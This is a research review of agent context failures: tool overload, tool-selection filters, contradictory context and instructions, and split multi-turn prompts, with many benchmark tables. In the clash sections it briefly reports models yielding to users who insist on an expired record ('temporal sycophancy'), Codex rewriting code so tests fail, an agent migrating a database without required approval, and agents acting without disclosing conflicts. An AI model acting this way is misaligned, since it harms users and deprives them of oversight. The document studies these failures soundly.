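Agents in companies may have hundreds of tools. For *ComplexMCP*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) built seven simulated applications, including a shop, a chat service and a stock-trading program, and gave models more than 300 tools in total. Each of the 47 tasks counted as complete only if the agent made every required change and no others.

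The researchers gave four models the tools they needed, then added irrelevant ones until the list was complete. The complete list takes up about 30,000 tokens, so the models had to handle a longer context as well as irrelevant tools. Neither did much harm to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which are older, performed markedly worse once the list exceeded 300 tools, perhaps partly because of the length.

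Gemini 3 Flash did best of the models tested on the full list, but it completed only 55.3% of the tasks, while human volunteers completed 93.6%. Since adding irrelevant tools barely affected it, most of its failures must have other causes. For example, Li and colleagues often saw agents act without first checking the state of an application. In one task, a shopping cart already contained a banana, and the agent bought it along with the items the user wanted.

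*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) found more damage in an agent that operates a computer. At each step, the agent could either click and type or call a tool. The harness normally showed only the tools for the application in use. With this selection, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 20.5% of tasks within 15 steps, and with all 158 tools it completed 15.5%. The loss was confined to tasks in which tools help, where the success rate fell from 24.9% to 18.0%. On the others it stayed at 9.9%. The longer list made the model less likely to use tools at all, rather than causing a rush of unnecessary calls.

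Listing the selected tools in random instead of alphabetical order raised the success rate from 20.5% to 22.7%, although the tools and the length were the same. A two-point difference between tool lists may therefore have nothing to do with irrelevant material. The overloaded list did worse than a well-chosen one, but the model still completed twice as many tasks with it as with no tools at all (7.4%).

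### Choosing tools before each call

To avoid possible harm from spare tools, a harness can show the model only the tools it probably needs. It usually ranks tools by how closely their descriptions match the request, in wording or meaning, and puts the top few in the context. In an example from the course lesson *Why short context fails*, a customer asks about an order. The harness selects the tools for looking up and updating orders, and a better description helps the model choose the lookup tool.

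An agent with such a harness can fail because the right tool is missing from the list or because the model chooses another:

P(success) = P(right tool on the list) × P(model chooses it if it is on the list).

A shorter list usually raises the second probability and lowers the first. Repantis and colleagues measured both with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They combined 370 functions from the Berkeley leaderboard into one catalogue, including near-duplicates such as calc_area_triangle and calculate_triangle_area, and had the model choose one function for each of 120 requests. They tested lists of fixed length and also used a small program trained to decide how far down the ranking to go for each request.

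| Functions shown | Right one on the list | Chosen when on the list | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 65.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average, depending on the request | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Always 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Repantis and colleagues emphasise that Claude chose the right function more often from the shorter lists, 93.1% of the time against 87.1% from the longer ones. But the two figures cover different requests. The shorter lists omitted the right function more often, probably when the request was hard to match, and the 93.1% excludes those requests. The gap therefore overstates the benefit of showing fewer functions. Some of the errors may also have been harmless, since calc_area_triangle and calculate_triangle_area presumably do the same job.

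Overall, the fixed list of five did slightly better, by the equivalent of two requests in 120. The gap was wider on the 23 requests for which the right function ranked second to fifth, where Claude succeeded on 60.9% with five functions and about 48% with the shorter lists. The study did not test the full catalogue, so it does not show whether Claude needed a shortlist.

Improving the search can matter more than adjusting the length of the list. When Repantis and colleagues ranked the functions by meaning instead of shared words, the top five contained the right one for 97.5% of requests. A long list can also succeed by chance. *The 99% Success Paradox* (Repantis, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares search results with random picks. If five tools in a catalogue of 100 suit a task, 60 tools drawn at random will include at least one of them about 99% of the time, so a search method that achieves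 99% with a list of 60 is almost no better than chance.

Li and colleagues found in their simulated applications that a shortlist of tools can be far worse than the full list for tasks that need several tools.

| Tools in the context | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All, more than 300 | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| The 60 most similar to the request | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| The 30 most similar to the request | 13.5% | 11.3% |
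| A search tool, used as often as the model likes | 36.9% | 25.5% |

The request seldom mentions every tool the task requires. To send a message, an agent may first have to find the recipient's ID, unblock the contact and get permission, and the descriptions of those tools do not resemble "send a message". The hardest tasks need more than 30 different tools, so a list of 30 could not have been enough for them. The search tool did better because the model could look for a missing tool once it noticed the need, but a model that doesn't know a tool exists may not search for it. These two models had coped well with irrelevant tools, and the remedy hurt their performance much more than the irrelevant tools had.

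Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, tried selecting tools by what the agent can usefully do next. Their 102 artificial tasks involve calendars, email and files. To move a dentist appointment, for example, the agent must first find it and then update it. Tools for creating and deleting appointments are plausible but unneeded, and the update tool is useless until the agent has found the appointment. The table gives averages over four models.

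| Tools shown at each step | Average number | Tasks completed | Wrong calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 83% | 1.25 |
| The 10 best keyword matches | 10 | 72% | 1.93 |
| The 5 best keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 2.36 |
| Every tool that could run at that point | 5.7 | 65% | 1.98 |
| Every tool on the shortest path to the goal | 1.9 | 99% | 0.03 |
| Only the next tool on that path | 1 | 99% | 0.01 |

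Both keyword lists did worse than showing all 100 tools. A short list helps only if it contains the right tool, and keyword matching can drop that tool while keeping others that merely sound relevant.

The 99% in the last row is weaker evidence of the models' ability than it seems, because when the harness shows a single tool, the filter has already planned the task and the model has no choice left to make. The filter can do this only if someone has specified what each tool requires and produces, and has described the goal in the same terms. That may be feasible for moving appointments, but it would be hard for repairing an unfamiliar program. The gain also depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48% of the tasks with all 100 tools in view and 94% with the filter, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task even with all 100 in view.

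Ghaffari and colleagues found the same trade-off with documents. They gave GPT-4.1 100 questions, each of which required two particular paragraphs. The model received either a whole collection of documents or only the 16 paragraphs that best matched the question's keywords. For collections of up to 32,000 tokens, the selection made no clear difference. At 512,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 answered 57% correctly from the whole collection and 59% from the selection, which omitted at least one needed paragraph for 21 questions. On the other 79, it scored 71% with the selection and about 60% with the whole collection. Selecting 192 paragraphs instead of 16 kept both needed paragraphs for 93 questions and raised the overall score to 64%. With only 100 questions, that seven-point lead over the whole collection could be chance, and some of it may come from the shorter context.

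Selection usually saves tokens, but not always money. Suresh Babu and Iyer's filter reduced average token use per task from 24,569 to 2,405. In their tests, the harness did not need to send the full conversation history, but the coding agent's context includes that history after the tool definitions. Changing the definitions therefore prevents the provider from reusing its earlier computation for everything that follows them. At the prices Li and colleagues give for Gemini 3 Flash, reused input costs a tenth as much as new input. On the coding agent's fortieth call, removing all 6,000 tokens of tool definitions would mean paying full price for more than 160,000 tokens of history.

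## Context clash: contradictory information

Context clash occurs when a context contains two statements that cannot both be true, or two instructions that an agent cannot both follow, and this makes the response worse. A single false statement, however harmful, does not count, because nothing else in the context contradicts it. Statements that differ but are compatible do not count either. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, include granularity among their six types of conflict within a context, but two documents can differ in granularity and both be right, as when one dates an event to March and the other to 12 March. *MemConflict* (2026) includes preferences that depend on a condition. A user who wants short replies at work and long ones at home is consistent, but a memory that omits those conditions will look contradictory.

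### Four kinds of contradiction

| Kind | Example with the coding agent |
|---|---|
| An old fact and its update | The agent reads a time limit of 30 seconds in a file. A colleague changes it to 60, and the agent reads the file again. |
| Two current sources that disagree | The documentation gives a function's output in universal time, and a comment in the code gives it in local time. |
| Two conflicting instructions | One instruction file requires tabs and another requires spaces. |
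| Context against trained-in knowledge | The agent learned a library function under its old name, and the documentation uses a new one. |

The last kind falls outside the definition because only one of the two statements is in the context. It still complicates tests of the other kinds, since what a model learned in training may lead it to favour one side of a contradiction.

A contradictory context often contains a wrong statement, and a wrong statement can mislead a model without any contradiction. Separating the two effects takes three versions of a context, all of the same length. Let R be the success rate with only the right statement present, B the rate with both, and W the rate with only the wrong one. Then

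R − B

is the harm done by adding the contradicting statement, while R − W is the harm of being misinformed. Most benchmarks of clash measure only B. A low score then shows that models fail, but they might have failed without the contradiction too. With conflicting instructions there may be no right side at all, and the score measures a preference.

### An old fact next to its update

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) measured both R and B in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*. They gave two small models a question and four numbered statements, and explained that higher-numbered statements were newer and replaced any older ones they contradicted. In one version, the newest statement about the question's subject appeared with three unrelated ones. In the other, an outdated statement about the subject took the place of one of the unrelated ones. The table shows the share of 74 questions that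 each model answered correctly.

| Model | Newest statement only | Newest and outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3 14B, thinking off | 100% | 87.8% |

In all 50 cases where the outdated statement turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model gave the outdated value. Both versions contained the right answer and had the same number of statements, so the contradiction caused these errors.

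The facts were artificial, however, and the outdated ones often matched the real world. An older statement might say that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a newer one that Thomas Kyd did. The models answered "Thomas Kyd" when nothing in the context contradicted it, so knowledge from training was not enough to mislead them by itself, but it may have decided the answer when both names were present. Poikarayil and colleagues point out that using unfamiliar names or reversing the order would separate the effect of this knowledge from that of the outdated statement. They also did not test the outdated statement alone.

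In other runs, a search program gave Qwen2.5 between 64 and 512 tokens of statements from a longer history. The newest statement was always included, but accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as the number of tokens grew. Accuracy fell from 25.7% to 12.2% on questions with a contradiction and from 100% to 88.5% on questions without one. The contradiction accounts for most of the errors, but the extra statements lowered accuracy by a similar number of points on both kinds of question.

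Stronger models have little trouble with a clearly stated update. In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) gave frontier models invented histories in which each change was explicit, and they answered every question correctly. On 78 questions about facts that had changed in more natural conversations, GPT-5.4 scored 92% with all the relevant sessions in its context. It scored 77% when it had to rely on its own notes, which it rewrote after each session and kept to 300 characters. When asked where Rachel had moved, it replied that it had no information about Rachel, which is a missing fact rather than a clash. Patel concludes that models have trouble keeping the memory up to date, not understanding the change.

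People often reveal a change without stating it. A user who cycles to work might mention months later that they have broken a leg. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 such scenarios for *STALE* and placed the two remarks in histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In some, both remarks concern the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In others, a change in one thing affects another, as when a broken leg stops the user from cycling to work.

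Each scenario came with three questions, which the models answered in separate calls. The first asked directly whether the old fact still held. The second assumed it did ("Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?"). The third asked for something that depended on the new situation, such as a commuting plan for the week. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for changes to the same thing and the second is for knock-on effects.

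| Model | Asked directly | Old fact taken for granted | Request that depends on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% |

When asked directly, Gemini could usually tell that a fact was outdated, yet it accepted the same fact as a premise most of the time. Of the three questions, only the direct one prompts the model to check, so Gemini may have missed the change in the others rather than noticed and ignored it. The user also asserts the old fact in the second question, so going along with the user could explain the failure just as well as the old memory.

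Chao and colleagues report no results without the earlier remark, so their scores do not show how much harm the contradiction did. In some of their scenarios, the two remarks also do not strictly contradict each other. In one, the user mentions being used to the pace of life in Portland, then later mentions finding a bark scorpion that dry heat had driven indoors and into a boot. The system is supposed to infer that the user has moved away, but someone on a long trip could make both remarks.

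An analysis of attention in two Qwen models gives a hint of what goes wrong. Tokens in the later conversation attended little to the earlier one, so there was little sign that the models reconciled the two as they read. When the models handled the third question correctly, its tokens tended to attend relatively more to the later conversation. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation.

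### Files that change after the agent has read them

An agent's record of a file goes out of date as soon as someone edits the file. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) describe an agent that reads that a shop offers free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Someone lowers the threshold to 50, and the agent then tells a user that an order of 60 does not qualify.

Researchers built a benchmark to compare several ways of handling contradictions between an agent's context and its files, including Concord, their own program for repairing the context. They turned 40 questions into tasks in which the agent had to find facts in a folder of documents. They altered a fact before the agent read it and restored the original immediately afterwards, so the agent's context held the false version and the file held the true one.

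| Handling | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fact altered | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Old text left in the context | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Alert that the file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Agent must view the exact change before it answers | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord repairs the context | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The first row corresponds to R, but the second is closer to W than to B. Unless the agent reopened the file, its context held only the false version and nothing that contradicted it. The loss of 16 to 25 tasks therefore mostly measures the harm of outdated information.

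The runs with alerts provide more evidence about clash. GLM reread the file in 18 of its 40 tasks, which put both the old and new text in its context, and it answered 17 of those 18 correctly. It answered only six of the other 22 correctly. GLM chose when to reread, so the two groups may differ in other ways, but the contradiction seems to have done almost no harm once the new text was in context. This agrees with Patel's result for explicit updates.

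### Sources that disagree, and users who insist

When nothing indicates which of two sources is right, a good response reports the disagreement. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) hid two contradictory statements in texts of about 1,000 words. For almost every query, the models gave one answer without mentioning the other. The prompt had asked for only a name, but the models still missed a large majority of the contradictions without that restriction.

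*MoM* (2026), which proposes a memory system for agents, found that a model noticed conflicts far more often in a different setting. In each of 140 cases, two reports gave different locations for an object, and a later check established the correct one. With the plain reports stored in memory, the model flagged the disagreement 96.4% of the time. After the check, it gave the right location in only 57.1% of cases, so noticing a conflict again did not guarantee that the model would resolve it.

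In both tests, the problem is the contradiction itself, because neither statement is known to be wrong when the question is asked. If the context contained only one of them, a model would give a single confident answer, but nobody could count that as a success.

Contradictory information can lead an agent to take a wrong action. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 238 tasks with a simulated user and working tools. To succeed, the agent had to detect the conflict and avoid any prohibited action. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates after human checking.

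| Setting | Contradiction | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual requests | The user's claim and common knowledge | 7.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 67.6% (MiniMax-M3) |
| Online shop | The user's name and the record for their email address | 11.8% (gpt-oss-120b) | 73.1% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Personal assistant | An expired and a current record, with the user asking for the expired one | 23.0% (gpt-oss-120b) | 79.7% (Gemini 3 Flash) |

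Gemini 3 Flash did best in one setting and worst in another, so handling contradictions does not look like a single ability.

In one of the assistant tasks, the database listed a valid phone number and another marked as not in use. Some models correctly concluded that the second had expired, but when the user kept insisting on the expired number, models such as GPT-5.1 gave in and used it. Lyu and colleagues call this temporal sycophancy. They give an example but don't report how often it happens. The correct record was in the context throughout, and the agent had already interpreted it correctly, so the user's pressure probably changed the outcome. Runs in which the user asked only once would have measured the effect of that pressure. The benchmark also has no matching tasks without a conflict, which would show how often each model fails at the ordinary work.

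The factual requests belong to the excluded kind. For instance, a user asked for the import tariff on sushi and gave its country of origin as Korea. Most agents calculated the tariff for Korea, although they may well have known that sushi is Japanese.

The reverse also happens, when an agent's trained-in knowledge is out of date and it could look up the change. In *BLINDTOCHANGE*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) asked eight models for recommendations where an obvious candidate had recently died or left office. When asked directly, at high reasoning effort and with web search, the models almost always found out that a person had died. When the request didn't mention the person, accuracy fell by a median of 27.5 points. In 13 of 15 configurations, the agent never searched to check in more than three-quarters of these failures, so the new fact never entered its context to contradict what it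 had learned in training. This gap between being asked about a change and having to think of checking for it is much like the one in *STALE*.

### Conflicting instructions

Coding agents read an instruction file at the start of each session, which may no longer match the program it describes. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the file specified one convention and the existing code used another, such as printing messages instead of logging them. They then had Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (with GPT-6 Sol) add a feature to each project.

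The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rarely mentioned it, and in 20 of 80 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

Xu and Wu attribute this to the harness presenting the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions, so that text hidden in a web page or document cannot take control of an agent. To test the explanation, they added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, which gave existing code precedence over documentation and asked for a list of inconsistencies. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, and every test passed.

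The contradiction was still there, so most of the earlier result came from how the agents ranked the two sources. The study did not test agents without the project's instruction file, so it didn't measure how often they match existing code when nothing contradicts it. Following the file may not have been a mistake, since a team that has just chosen a new convention might update the file first, leaving the code out of date.

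McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested whether a contradictory instruction changes how often a coding agent follows the original one. One file told Claude Code to begin every function with a particular comment, supposedly for an audit. A second file either contained compatible advice or prohibited such comments inside functions. The prohibition made no detectable difference to how often the agent added the comment. The statistical analysis favoured no effect, and the experiment was large enough to detect a change of ten percentage points almost every time.

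This is the best-controlled test of conflicting instructions, and it found no clash, but it covers only an easy case. The required comment was specific and came with a reason, while the opposing rule was a general point of style. Two equally specific rules might cause more trouble.

Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, studied instructions with no agreed order of priority. Some agents receive a memory of the user's habits and a set of written procedures from a developer. In one of 52 scenarios, the memory records that the user deploys to one server, the procedure requires another, and the user asks the agent to deploy without naming either. The table shows how often three models followed the procedure. Each cell lists three figures in order: with the memory last, with the procedure last, and with the original order plus a rule that procedures always take precedence.

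| Model | Facts | Format of the reply | Steps to follow | Permission to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 / 69 / 41% | 39 / 21 / 65% | 48 / 76 / 36% | 77 / 95 / 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81 / 90 / 87% | 32 / 15 / 83% | 84 / 91 / 92% | 97 / 97 / 97% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 88 / 97 / 100% | 87 / 87 / 97% | 94 / 100 / 100% | 28 / 23 / 90% |

For facts and steps, all three models followed the procedure more often when it was closer to the request. Only the order had changed, so position caused the difference. For format, the two Llama models followed the procedure less often when it was closer, and Pandey has no explanation for this.

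Neither source is the correct one to follow, so these figures show which source the models tend to follow, not how often they make errors. Pandey did not test the procedure and the memory separately. Llama 3.1 8B might sometimes depart from a procedure even when nothing contradicts it, so its 52% cannot all be attributed to the conflict.

When the models acted through a tool, they wrote no text alongside the call in 98.8% of runs, so the user wasn't told about the conflict. That rate may reflect the test format more than the models, because the test examined the tool call, and a complete agent would normally write a message after the tool finished, as Claude Code did when it reported conflicts to Xu and Wu. Even then, the user would learn of the conflict too late to stop an irreversible action.

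Breunig predicted that agents connected to outside tools would encounter tool descriptions that clash with the rest of the prompt. There is little evidence for this. *CONTRA* (2026), a study of personal agents, describes cases in which a user's instruction conflicted with a safety procedure in a tool or skill description. The agent frequently followed the user without mentioning the conflict. In one case, the description warned against a particular command and offered a safer alternative. These findings are qualitative, and the study did not test the effect of changing the tool description or the user's instruction. *Experience Rot* included such a comparison, but the conflict was between a tool definition and the agent's own history.

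### Removing the outdated side or asking the model to choose

A harness can deal with some contradictions before the model sees them. Concord links each piece of text in the context to the file it came from and watches for edits. It replaces the old text in place if the edit is small, but removes it and makes the agent read the file again if the edit is large. Across the three models, Concord used 46.4% fewer tokens than making the agent view each change. Costs could fall by less than that, because editing earlier text limits how much computation the provider can reuse.

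Concord works because a program can tell which version of a file is current without interpreting the file's contents. The prototype detects only edits made through one tool, and it does not revise plans or summaries that the agent has already based on the old text. A conclusion that the coding agent had drawn from an outdated test report would therefore stay in its notes.

Comparing files cannot establish that a broken leg rules out cycling. Chao and colleagues therefore built CUPMEM, which has a model decide, whenever new information arrives, which stored memories it makes obsolete. The system also searches related areas, so news of a house move can invalidate a memory about the user's commute. It answers later questions using only memories still marked as current.

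With CUPMEM, GPT-4o-mini's overall score on *STALE* rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. When both remarks concerned the same thing, the model rejected outdated premises in 78% of cases, up from 0% without CUPMEM, but it scored only 32% on requests that depended on the change, less than half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's score with the plain history. CUPMEM also relies on a fixed list of the aspects of a user's life that can change.

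Retrieving the newer memory alone did not help much. LightMem, an existing memory system, found the new information for 77.5% of the direct and premise questions. Even when it found this information, it failed 99% of the time on questions that assumed the old fact was still true. It had usually stored both memories as equally valid.

Removing one of two conflicting reports is risky when nobody yet knows which is right. Graphiti, another memory system, kept both of *MoM*'s conflicting reports valid in only 10.7% of cases, and after the later check it answered correctly 39.3% of the time. *MoM* stored both reports as disputed, recorded the outcome of the check, and answered correctly 97.9% of the time. A simpler approach applies fixed rules and leaves a dispute open when they cannot decide it. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared such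 rules with a memory that always keeps the latest entry. The rules cut wrong replacements by 67.8% on one set of questions and 45.3% on another, but settled fewer cases.

Asking models to resolve contradictions has had mixed results. Poikarayil and colleagues told Qwen2.5 exactly how to recognise the newer statement, but it still chose the older one more than half the time. An alert that a file had changed recovered only six to eight of the lost tasks per model. Xu and Wu's sentence was far more effective, probably because it specified which side should take precedence and current agents are good at following such a rule. OpenAI's guidance for GPT-5.1 instead advises developers to check their prompts for conflicting instructions.

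A rule of precedence can also make a model follow the wrong source. Without one, GPT-OSS usually declined actions that the user's memory prohibited, such as migrating a database without approval. Pandey's rule did not mention safety or permissions, but with it the model followed the procedure and acted in 90% of these cases. Xu and Wu's sentence could cause a similar error in a project where the instruction file is right and the code is out of date, but their experiment did not include such a case.

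## The split-prompt experiment and the overlap between categories

Breunig's main evidence for context clash is an experiment in which the user never says anything contradictory. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave models the details of a task over several turns instead of all at once, and performance fell by an average of 39%. Often the problem starts when the model answers before it has all the details and then relies on that answer. This could count as poisoning, confusion or clash, which raises the question of how distinct the categories are.

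### Splitting a task over several turns

Laban and colleagues took 600 tasks from existing tests, covering Python functions, database queries, function calls, school mathematics, table captions, and summaries of about twenty documents. They used a language model to split each request into pieces. The first piece stated the general goal, and each later piece added one detail. They then checked and edited the pieces by hand.

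In the split version, GPT-4o mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn, in its own words. The model under test was not told about the setup. It could respond with a question, a discussion of the problem or an attempted answer. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had no pieces left, so a wrong early answer was not itself penalized.

One of the mathematics problems concerns Jay, who is making snowballs.

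| Turn | What the user reveals | What the model can work out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question: how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight? | Nothing yet |
| 2 | The fight is with his sister | Nothing yet |
| 3 | He makes 20 snowballs an hour | A rate, but no target |
| 4 | He needs 60 | 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours, if none melt |
| 5 | Two melt every 15 minutes | Eight melt per hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 60 ÷ 12 = 5 hours |

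In an invented continuation, a model answers "3 hours" after the fourth turn. When the fifth turn mentions the melting, the model keeps its answer and adds a correction. In three hours 24 snowballs melt, and Jay needs 24 ÷ 20 = 1.2 hours to replace them, which makes 4.2 hours. But more snowballs melt during those 1.2 hours, so the model would have to repeat the correction forever (3 + 1.2 + 0.48 + …) to reach the correct answer of 5 hours. A model given all five pieces together could subtract the melting rate from the rate at which Jay makes snowballs.

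Laban and colleagues compared the split version with the original request and with a list of all the pieces in a single message. The list checked whether the rewording had lost information, since models would then have done badly on the list too. They tested 15 models and ran each version of each task ten times, for more than 200,000 conversations. Models performed 95.1% as well with the list as with the original request, but only about 61% as well with the split version. Every model did worse with the split version on every kind of task.

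### The scores for o3

OpenAI's o3 performed 98.1% as well on the list as on the original requests, and 64.1% as well on the split version. Breunig reports these percentages as scores, writing that o3's score dropped from 98.1 to 64.1. They can't be scores out of 100, because DeepSeek-R1 has 103.6 for the list. The table shows o3's actual scores. The averages in the last row are not from the paper.

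| Task | Original request | List of pieces | Split over turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 86.4 | 87.2 | 53.0 |
| Database queries | 92.0 | 83.3 | 35.4 |
| Function calls | 89.8 | 91.5 | 60.2 |
| Table captions | 40.2 | 39.4 | 21.7 |
| Mathematics | 81.6 | 80.0 | 63.1 |
| Summaries | 30.7 | 30.4 | 26.5 |
| Average | 70.1 | 68.6 | 43.3 |

Laban and colleagues calculated the 64.1 by dividing o3's split-prompt score by its original score for each of the six tasks and averaging the results. The overall figure of 39% is also an average of relative losses. Breunig's slip makes o3 look almost perfect on complete requests, but he gets the size of the loss about right, since it is more than a third on either reading.

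### Lost ability and lost reliability

Because each task had ten runs, Laban and colleagues could measure how much a model's results varied. They define ability (which they call aptitude) as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles:

A = P₉₀, U = P₉₀ − P₁₀.

Splitting the original request lowered ability by an average of 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. In split conversations, a model's best and worst runs on the same task differed by about 50 points. Laban and colleagues conclude that splitting a request mainly makes models less reliable.

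That conclusion depends heavily on the measure. On four of the six kinds of task, a run scores either 0 or 100. A task that a model solves in seven runs out of ten therefore has an ability of 100 and an unreliability of 100, and so does a task that it solves in only three. If success falls from ten runs in ten to three in ten, measured ability stays at 100. The finding means that models could still solve most of the tasks some of the time, which is useful to someone who can start a new conversation, but it does not mean that unreliability has a separate cause.

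Making the models less random did little to make them reliable in split conversations. Setting GPT-4o's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero cut its unreliability on original requests from 17.8 to 2.8. In split conversations its unreliability was still about 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Laban and colleagues suggest that one different word in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

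### What the other versions rule out

The effect does not require a long conversation. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the researchers divided 31 requests into one to eight pieces. The models became much less reliable with two pieces, and further splitting made little difference.

Spreading a task over several turns is not enough to lower scores either. The same two models translated ten-sentence German documents, receiving two more sentences in each turn, and their scores did not fall. A new sentence leaves the earlier translation intact, whereas the detail that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

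Laban and colleagues also tried repeating the details. In one version, the user restated all earlier pieces in every turn. In another, the user added a final message containing all the pieces, and the model got one more attempt. The table gives averages for the four kinds of task whose answers are either right or wrong.

| Version | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 86.8 | 93.0 |
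| List of pieces | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Split over turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Split, with earlier pieces repeated in each turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Split, with all pieces repeated in a final message | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The final message holds the same information as the list, but the scores are 14 to 18 points lower. The model has just received every detail again, so forgetting can't explain the gap. The main difference is the earlier conversation, including the model's own replies. That conversation also makes the context longer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the replies.

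The logs also point to those replies. On programming and mathematics tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This is a correlation, and the model may answer some problems early because they look easier than they are. Parts of early attempts also seem to remain in the final ones. Even the correct programs were 27% longer in split conversations than after a complete request. In one conversation about calories, Llama 3.1 8B began by describing four irrelevant pastries and ended by giving the total for only one kind of muffin.

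The thinking models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much performance as the other models when the prompt was split. But self-conditioning disappeared in the thinking models that Sinha and colleagues tested, so the two effects are probably different. A model given a split prompt has to guess the missing details or wait for them, and according to Laban and colleagues, thinking models write longer replies, which tend to contain more guesses.

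### One result, several categories

Breunig presents this experiment under context clash, but when explaining why the models did worse, writes, "The answer is Context Confusion." Breunig then describes wrong early answers that stay in the context and influence the final one, which sounds most like poisoning. Jay's "3 hours" partly fits all four definitions.

| Category | What fits | What does not |
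|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | A false statement stays in the context, and the model builds on it. | "3 hours" was correct for the details known at the time. |
| Distraction | The model patches its old answer instead of making a new plan. | The context is short. |
| Confusion | The model doesn't need its old answer, and using it makes the new one worse. | The old answer is about the task, so it is not plainly irrelevant. |
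| Clash | "3 hours" contradicts what follows from the melting. | The user's five messages agree with one another. |

The name affects which remedy a developer would try first. For poisoning, they would correct the old answer. For clash, they would mark which statement is current. For confusion, they would delete the old answer as clutter, and for distraction, they would break up the history.

### Removing the model's earlier answers

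If early answers cause the loss, removing them should reverse it. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 103 of the split mathematics problems. The experiment kept all the user's messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with a short placeholder. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and three smaller open ones, recovered part of the lost accuracy. In some of the recovered cases, the model had previously built on a detail it had invented, or carried a faulty argument forward until it declared the problem impossible.

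Early answers therefore explain some of the loss, though this test may understate how much. The placeholder came with an instruction to "focus only on answering the user's most recent message", which is poor advice when the answer depends on five messages. The placeholder also removed any useful work the model had done, but it shortened the context, which may have helped.

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same problem in ordinary use. They use the term context pollution for errors, made-up details or habits of style that carry over from a model's earlier replies into later ones. They had GPT-5.2 write replies in 150 real conversations, and a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, found context pollution in 104 of 729 turns (14.3%). Most often, GPT-5.2 kept to the content or style of an earlier reply when the user had asked for something else. In one example, a user asks for code that groups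 data using UMAP and later asks for t-SNE instead. The model keeps a setting from the UMAP code, which causes a bug. It writes correct code when its earlier reply is removed from the context.

To rule out length as the cause, Huang and colleagues took 96 of the polluted turns and replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. The pollution disappeared in every case. This was almost bound to happen, because the judge checked for material from earlier replies and the new text contained none. It would be better to measure whether the new responses were more accurate. Rerunning the turns with their original histories would show how often the pollution disappears by chance.

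In one of these runs, GPT-5.2 apologised for its "unrelated garbage text", although the researchers had inserted it. A model may give extra weight to text that appears where its own replies would be, whoever wrote it.

But earlier replies are often useful. In real conversations, removing all of them somewhat lowered the quality of new responses, according to a GPT-5 judge. One-sentence summaries of the replies often worked as well as the full text.

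### Tracing failures to earlier replies

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, estimated how many failures begin in earlier turns. They collected failed conversations about problems that the same model usually solved when given all the information at once, and asked GPT-4o to identify the root cause of each failure. GPT-4o attributed 70% to 90% of the failures to earlier replies. Some of those replies were wrong, and others, like "3 hours", looked correct but became misleading once the user added information. The remaining failures were new mistakes in the final turn. GPT-4o assigned these causes by reading the conversations afterwards, so they are weaker evidence than the results Huang and colleagues got by removing the replies.

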